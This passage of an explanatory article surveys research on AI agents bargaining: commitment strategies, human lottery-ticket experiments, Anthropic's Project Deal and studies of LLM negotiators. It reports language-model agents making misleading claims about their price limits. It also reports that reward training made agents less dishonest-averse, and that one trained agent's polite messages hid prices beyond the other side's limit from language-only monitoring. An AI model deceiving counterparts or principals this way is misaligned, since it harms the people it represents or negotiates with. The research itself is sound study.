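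DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that agents are this accommodating. Their main theorem guarantees each agent only the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, that is 1 for each principal. For the computer hour, it is 0 for agent 1 and 1/2 for agent 2. Agent 1 can't use more than 30 minutes, so agent 2 would have the other 30 even if it conceded everything. Offering agent 2 those 30 minutes after a clash therefore doesn't reward it for refusing to concede. Agent 1 is guaranteed nothing because agent 2 could use the whole hour.

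The theorem requires each agent to be certain that the other won't bargain harder in response to its offer of a fallback. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges a design flaw that makes this belief questionable: the published program offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other agent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only if the other agent doesn't do so seems to solve the problem, but he says this still needs a formal check.

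It is also unclear whether current AI systems would use these methods well. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to look for failures in language models, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstanding what a safe Pareto improvement is. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even with substantial background material, but he describes this evidence as anecdotal. These tests would come closest to updating the 2021 experiments, although they concern how agents handle conflicting demands rather than which norms they learn.

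### When to commit, and what to find out first

So far, both agents have submitted their programs at the same time. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, agents can instead commit at different times or in several steps, and can decide how much to learn about each other's commitments before making their own.

The model divides an interaction at a time T, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs report their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. Before T, an agent can do three things:

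- commit to a program, or to some limits on the program it will choose later
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, for example by thinking more or developing better ways to make commitments credible

The outcome for the computer hour depends on which agent commits first. If agent 1 visibly commits to claiming 1 while agent 2 is still free to choose, agent 2's best response is to accept 1/2. If agent 2 commits first, agent 1's best response is to accept 2/3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit quickly, but if both commit before either learns what the other has done, they get nothing.

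Agents might try to avoid this with conditional commitments. Agent 1 could insist on its claim unless it finds that agent 2 has already committed to an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni's agenda points out that an agent may fear exploitation if others can see that it will back down. Each agent may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

An agent can also protect itself by refusing to receive the other's messages. Suppose agent 2 wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. In the meantime, agent 1 might rush to commit to a high demand, but only if it expects agent 2 to see the commitment and give way. Agent 2 removes that incentive by blocking the messages. The danger is that agent 1 may do the same, so that each makes demands without knowing what the other has already committed to.

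Unlike the theory of program equilibrium, the model does not assume that each agent's program is a best response to the other's actual program. Suppose each agent must either insist on its own standard or accept the other's. Agent 1 is guaranteed 2/3 if it accepts, so it does better to insist if it thinks agent 2 will accept with a probability above 2/3. Agent 2 is guaranteed 1/2 if it accepts, so it does better to insist if it thinks agent 1 will accept with a probability above 3/4. If each thinks the other will accept with a probability of 80%, both insist and both get 0, even though each made the best choice given its mistaken beliefs. Being able to read the other agent's program doesn't prevent this if an agent has to commit before that program exists.

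DiGiovanni's model allows for commitments that settle only part of an agent's policy. For example, an agent could hand its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or its developers could write a norm of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. It may matter whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after it sets its demands. If it adopts the goal first, it still has something to lose when others threaten that goal, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target a surrogate goal instead of what it values now, it can demand more at little risk to itself. Its partner would then have good reason to refuse the arrangement.

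## What people and AI agents notice about the fairness of a deal

The agents in the last section disagreed about fairness, but each knew which standard it held and whether an offer met it. Experiments suggest that people and language models often know neither when they bargain.

Some of the experiments measure outcomes (what each side got), and some measure perceived fairness (how the parties judged the deal). A few bear on the ability to verify (whether a party could have discovered from its own evidence that a deal was unfair). These can differ, because someone who got a poor deal may be quite happy with it.

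### Bargaining over lottery tickets

The Nash solution depends on each bargainer's attitude to risk, which is hard to observe. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes how the two researchers avoided this problem in an experiment published in 1979. Two people at separate computer terminals bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player had their own cash prize, and the two prizes could differ. A player with 70 tickets had a 70% chance of winning their prize and otherwise won nothing. If the players ran out of time without agreeing, neither won anything.

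Each player could receive only one of two amounts, so attitudes to risk made no difference and the number of tickets measured the player's utility. A larger prize only changes the unit of that player's utility scale. Every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution therefore gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them.

Each person played four games against different opponents. Both players knew both prizes in one group of 11 pairs, while players in another group of 8 pairs knew only their own prize. The last two columns show player 1's average lead in tickets.

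| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Limit on player 2 | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

The players divided the tickets almost equally unless the prizes were unequal and both players knew it. In that case, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets, about 67 on average in the game without a limit. Giving that player 75 tickets would have equalized their expected winnings at about 94 cents each. Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that these agreements clustered around two points, equal tickets and equal expected winnings.

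Giving both players equal expected winnings is the egalitarian solution with dollars as the common unit, and players can apply it only if they know both prizes. They can recognize an equal division of tickets from the terms of the deal alone.

Limiting player 2 to 60 tickets also tests the Nash solution against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Player 1 could get up to 100 tickets, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the players 62.5 and 37.5, a lead of 25 for player 1. When the prizes were equal, the actual lead was close to zero, as the Nash solution predicts.

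But people don't follow all of Nash's axioms either. Roth and Malouf describe an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975), in which ten pairs of players sat face to face and each pair divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. The Nash solution is 30 chips each, but all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player with 1-cent chips and 20 to the other, so each player got 40 cents. This violates scale invariance if utility is proportional to money, as Nydegger and Owen assumed. The agreements in the 1979 experiment varied much more, and Roth and Malouf suggest this may be because the players were anonymous.

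*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) also reviews an experiment that tested whether players simply argue for whatever their information allows. The experimenters stated the prizes in chips that had a cash value. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same offers and arguments as players who knew both cash prizes, with "chips" in place of "dollars". Yet they divided the tickets about equally, however unequal the numbers of chips. People apparently considered money a relevant basis for comparison, but not chips.

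### Whose knowledge matters

In these experiments, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player could win $20 and the other $5. With 50 tickets each, their expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. If the $20 player gets 20 tickets and the $5 player gets 80, each can expect $4.

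Roth and Murnighan tested four versions: neither player knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. They ran each version in two ways. In one, it was common knowledge who knew what. In the other, the players didn't know whether their opponent knew both prizes.

The result depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. When that player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each, even if the $20 player knew both prizes. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player.

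The robots could face a similar choice in the earlier example where agent 2's block operations take three times as much electricity as agent 1's. If they bargained as these people did, agent 1 would push for equal gains in electricity only if it knew how much agent 2 used.

The players' knowledge also affected how often talks failed. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, puts the failure rate in the three ticket experiments at 8% to 33%. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, failures were significantly more common when the $5 player knew both prizes and it was not common knowledge who knew what, even though all the players knew which divisions of the tickets were possible. The highest rate, 33%, came when the $20 player did not know the other prize and the $5 player was unaware of this. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell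 this doubt from a bargaining trick.

When the players did not know who knew what, better-informed $5 players demanded more tickets but reached agreement less often. Roth reports that these effects cancelled out, leaving their average payoff unchanged. For example, 60 tickets with a one-third chance of failure are worth 40 tickets on average, the same as 50 tickets with a one-fifth chance of failure.

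These experiments varied what each player knew, so they show what happens when a player can't check whether a deal meets a standard. They measured outcomes, and the evidence on perceived fairness comes from the players' messages. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. Crawford reports that many $5 players said they suspected unfair treatment, but most still accepted 50 tickets.

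According to the unraveling argument, silence should suggest that the other prize is large. The $5 players' suspicions were consistent with this, but they could not tell from a suspicion exactly which division to demand instead. Crawford argues that they settled to avoid a failure to agree. In his account, people share a ranking of standards: equal money, then equal tickets, then equal chips. They use the highest standard they can apply with the information both have, including anything a player chooses to reveal. A player who withholds a fact can therefore influence which standard they use.

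Roth and Schoumaker add that experience can support different standards. They imagine someone who has always received 80% of the money from opponents secretly working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this history would take a large risk by demanding half. In their experiment, bargainers with different expectations got different payoffs, and these expectations could be self-sustaining. The division people come to expect may therefore be stable without being fair by any other standard.

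### People whose AI agents did worse

When AI agents bargain for people, a person may get a worse deal because the other side has a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 employees in December 2025. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. AI agents then negotiated on their behalf in ordinary language, each with a budget of $100. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

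Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If we add the two effects, an item cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, and the median price was $12. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

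Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose their own deals. Opus may therefore have found better opportunities as well as negotiating better prices. The evidence that Opus was more likely to sell any given item is weaker, because its advantage of about 7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from all four markets before they learned which market was real or how the markets differed. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, a difference that was not significant. People were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but this difference was not significant either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11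 preferred their results with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the nearly identical fairness ratings suggest.

An average near 4 could mean that people considered most deals fair, or that deals unfair to one party balanced those unfair to the other. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, the average could hide the disadvantage of having Haiku as an agent. People with Haiku tended to pay too much as buyers and receive too little as sellers, which would push the ratings in opposite directions.

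The rankings don't show whether people noticed a difference, because only 28 people took part. Of these, 17 preferred Opus, but at least 20 would have had to for the difference to be significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The result is consistent with people noticing nothing, but also with people noticing a modest difference.

The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and the stakes were small. People who hire an agent to negotiate a salary or a lease might examine the result more closely.

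Project Deal measured outcomes and perceived fairness but did not test whether people could verify that a deal was fair. The survey showed participants the results of all four markets, so the bike's seller could compare $65 with $38. Outside an experiment, the seller would see only one price. Even with both prices, the seller could not tell which one divided the gains equally without knowing how much the buyer was willing to pay.

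### Language models with private prices

Two AI agents might do better if they know each other's price limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers of cheap goods. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest. For example, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the average of the two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's.

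Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared three kinds of information:

- Both agents know both limits.
- One agent knows both, while the other knows only its own and the range of the first agent's.
- Each agent knows only its own limit and the range of the other's.

The second kind has two versions, one with an informed buyer and one with an informed seller. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself 80 times in each of the four resulting conditions. They reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time.

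When both agents knew both limits, the average price was close to the midpoint between them, which is the equal-gains solution. The average deviation was at most 7% of the surplus.

When only one agent knew both limits, the uninformed agent did better. The informed agent got less than half of the surplus in every model, whichever side was informed, although it should take most of the surplus according to the theory that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite. In the table, honesty is the informed agent's score on a scale from 0 to 4.

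| Model | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's share of surplus | Honesty as seller, as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09, 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04, 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20, 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13, 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25, 1.23 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents conceded to the ambitious demands of agents that knew less. At one point the researchers instead attribute the price gaps to concessions by the uninformed side, but the paper's figures contradict this.

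GPT-5.2, which could see both agents' true limits, rated their honesty. On its scale, 2 means withholding information without lying, 1 means making misleading but technically true claims, and 0 means lying outright. The informed agents did not get the larger share, but they did mislead their partners, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

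The judge also scored how readily the uninformed agents believed what they heard. A score of 2 means evaluating claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them. The averages were between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither agent knew the other's limit, nearly all the averages were below 2.

These scores reflect what an observer who knows both agents' limits can detect. The other agent did not know the speaker's limit, so it may not have been able to recognise the same claims as misleading. The experiment measured outcomes and conduct, but not whether either agent considered the deal fair.

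When each agent knew only its own limit, three of the models had average shares within 3% of the surplus of an equal split, but individual deals may still have been very unequal. If two agents always traded rice at $2.10, a price both can accept whatever their limits are, their average shares would be about equal even though some deals would give nearly all the surplus to the buyer and others nearly all of it to the seller. Because such a price exists, the high rate of agreement does not conflict with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which requires the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible limits to overlap.

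The results seem to conflict with Roth and Murnighan's experiment, where informed $5 players got more tickets on average in the deals they reached, although many still settled for 50. But the information was different. Knowing about the $20 prize gave the $5 player a new argument about fairness without changing the utilities at stake. The language models knew the other side's limit, and therefore how much it could still concede, but failed to use that advantage.

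### Training an agent to get better prices

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus in the condition it trained on. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method. The trained agents also became less honest, by 0.35 points for the buyer and up to 0.72 for the seller.

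In one case, the trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. The buyer could have noticed this without knowing anything about the seller, by comparing the price with the limit in its instructions. Agents may therefore fail even checks that depend only on their own preferences. The buyer was a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger one might have refused. A few lines of ordinary code that rejected any price above the limit would have prevented the loss.

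When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the sellers usually gained at the buyers' expense rather than settling on equal shares. More talks also failed, which reduced the agents' total gains by up to 14% of the surplus when their information was unequal. In one example from this training, the messages were almost the same polite remarks as before, but the prices went past the other side's limit, so someone monitoring only the language would have missed the change.

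Telling agents to bargain hard had much less effect in Project Deal. Some participants asked for aggressive tactics, but these made no significant difference to their sales or to the prices they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. This doesn't contradict the training result, because an instruction to bargain hard is different from training on thousands of rewarded deals. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

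### Checking the rules of a negotiation

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested software that checks agents' messages before delivering them. They designed it for Agent2Agent, Google's communication standard that agents can use to delegate tasks and negotiate. The standard governs how messages travel but does not ensure that a negotiation is efficient or fair.

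The checking layer compares each message with the rules of the negotiation. It sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the layer delivers the offer but flags it as a possible mistake. It also keeps a record of every message.

In the first task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, agent 1 valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, while agent 2's values were the reverse. Splitting both goods evenly would give each agent a total value of 150, but giving all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2 would give each 200.

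Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The agents talked freely, used a structured format, or used the format with the checking layer. For negotiations that ended in a deal, the table shows the average share of the best possible total, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% (10) | 76% (9) |
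| Structured format | 76% (15) | 84% (7) |
| Structured format with checks | 78% (8) | 83% (6) |

Checking made the results more consistent but hardly improved them on average. With the structured format, every negotiation ended in a deal, with or without checks. In free conversation, the measured deal rates were 90% for Llama 3.1 and 93% for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers read the transcripts of Llama 3.1's three failures and found that two were agreements their software had missed.

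In their discussion, Albayaydh and Zhao say that some agents defaulted to an even split because it "sounds fair". Their results include no count of such cases, and the averages can't supply one. If agent 1 gets a units of A and b units of B, the total value is

2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b.

The best total is 400, so the agents achieve 75% of it whenever a equals b. This happens when they split both goods evenly, but also when agent 1 takes everything. We would expect the averages near 75% if the agents often split both goods evenly, but the averages don't prove that they did.

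One transcript ended in an agreement on 60 units of A and 40 of B. If agent 1 received these in the basic version of the task, each agent got 160. Their gains are equal, and neither would prefer the other's share. The same is true of the even split, so an agent that accepts it is right that it is fair by several standards, but overlooks that another fair deal would be better for both.

An agent can't discover this waste from its own preferences alone, because it doesn't know that the other agent values the goods differently. It could find out by proposing a trade, such as 10 units of B for 10 units of A. The checking layer doesn't detect the waste, since wasteful offers can follow every rule of the negotiation.

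The second task was an auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so each agent's best strategy was to bid its true value. The agent that valued the item at 90 won every time with both models. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Anyone who looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the models. The auction also required each bidder to commit to a bid and later reveal it, so the layer could confirm that the two numbers matched. But the layer couldn't check a bid against what the item was worth to the bidder. An agent that valued the item at 90 could commit to 75, reveal 75, and pass.

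The study measured outcomes and truthfulness and tested a way to verify that agents follow the rules, but it did not measure perceived fairness. Both models are far weaker than today's best, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, so the task offers little evidence about fair division.

Llama 4 Scout's perfect record also seems to conflict with the misleading claims that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found in every model they tested, but both the models and the incentives were different. An agent can gain by misstating its limit in a price negotiation if the other side believes it, but a false bid can't improve its result in the auction. Llama 3.1's errors look more like imprecision than strategy, because its winning bids fell on both sides of 90 and averaged less than 1 below it. Even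 if agent 1 bid its true value in such an auction, agent 2 would have little evidence that agent 1 would state that value honestly under the equal-gains rule, where agent 1 gains by understating it.
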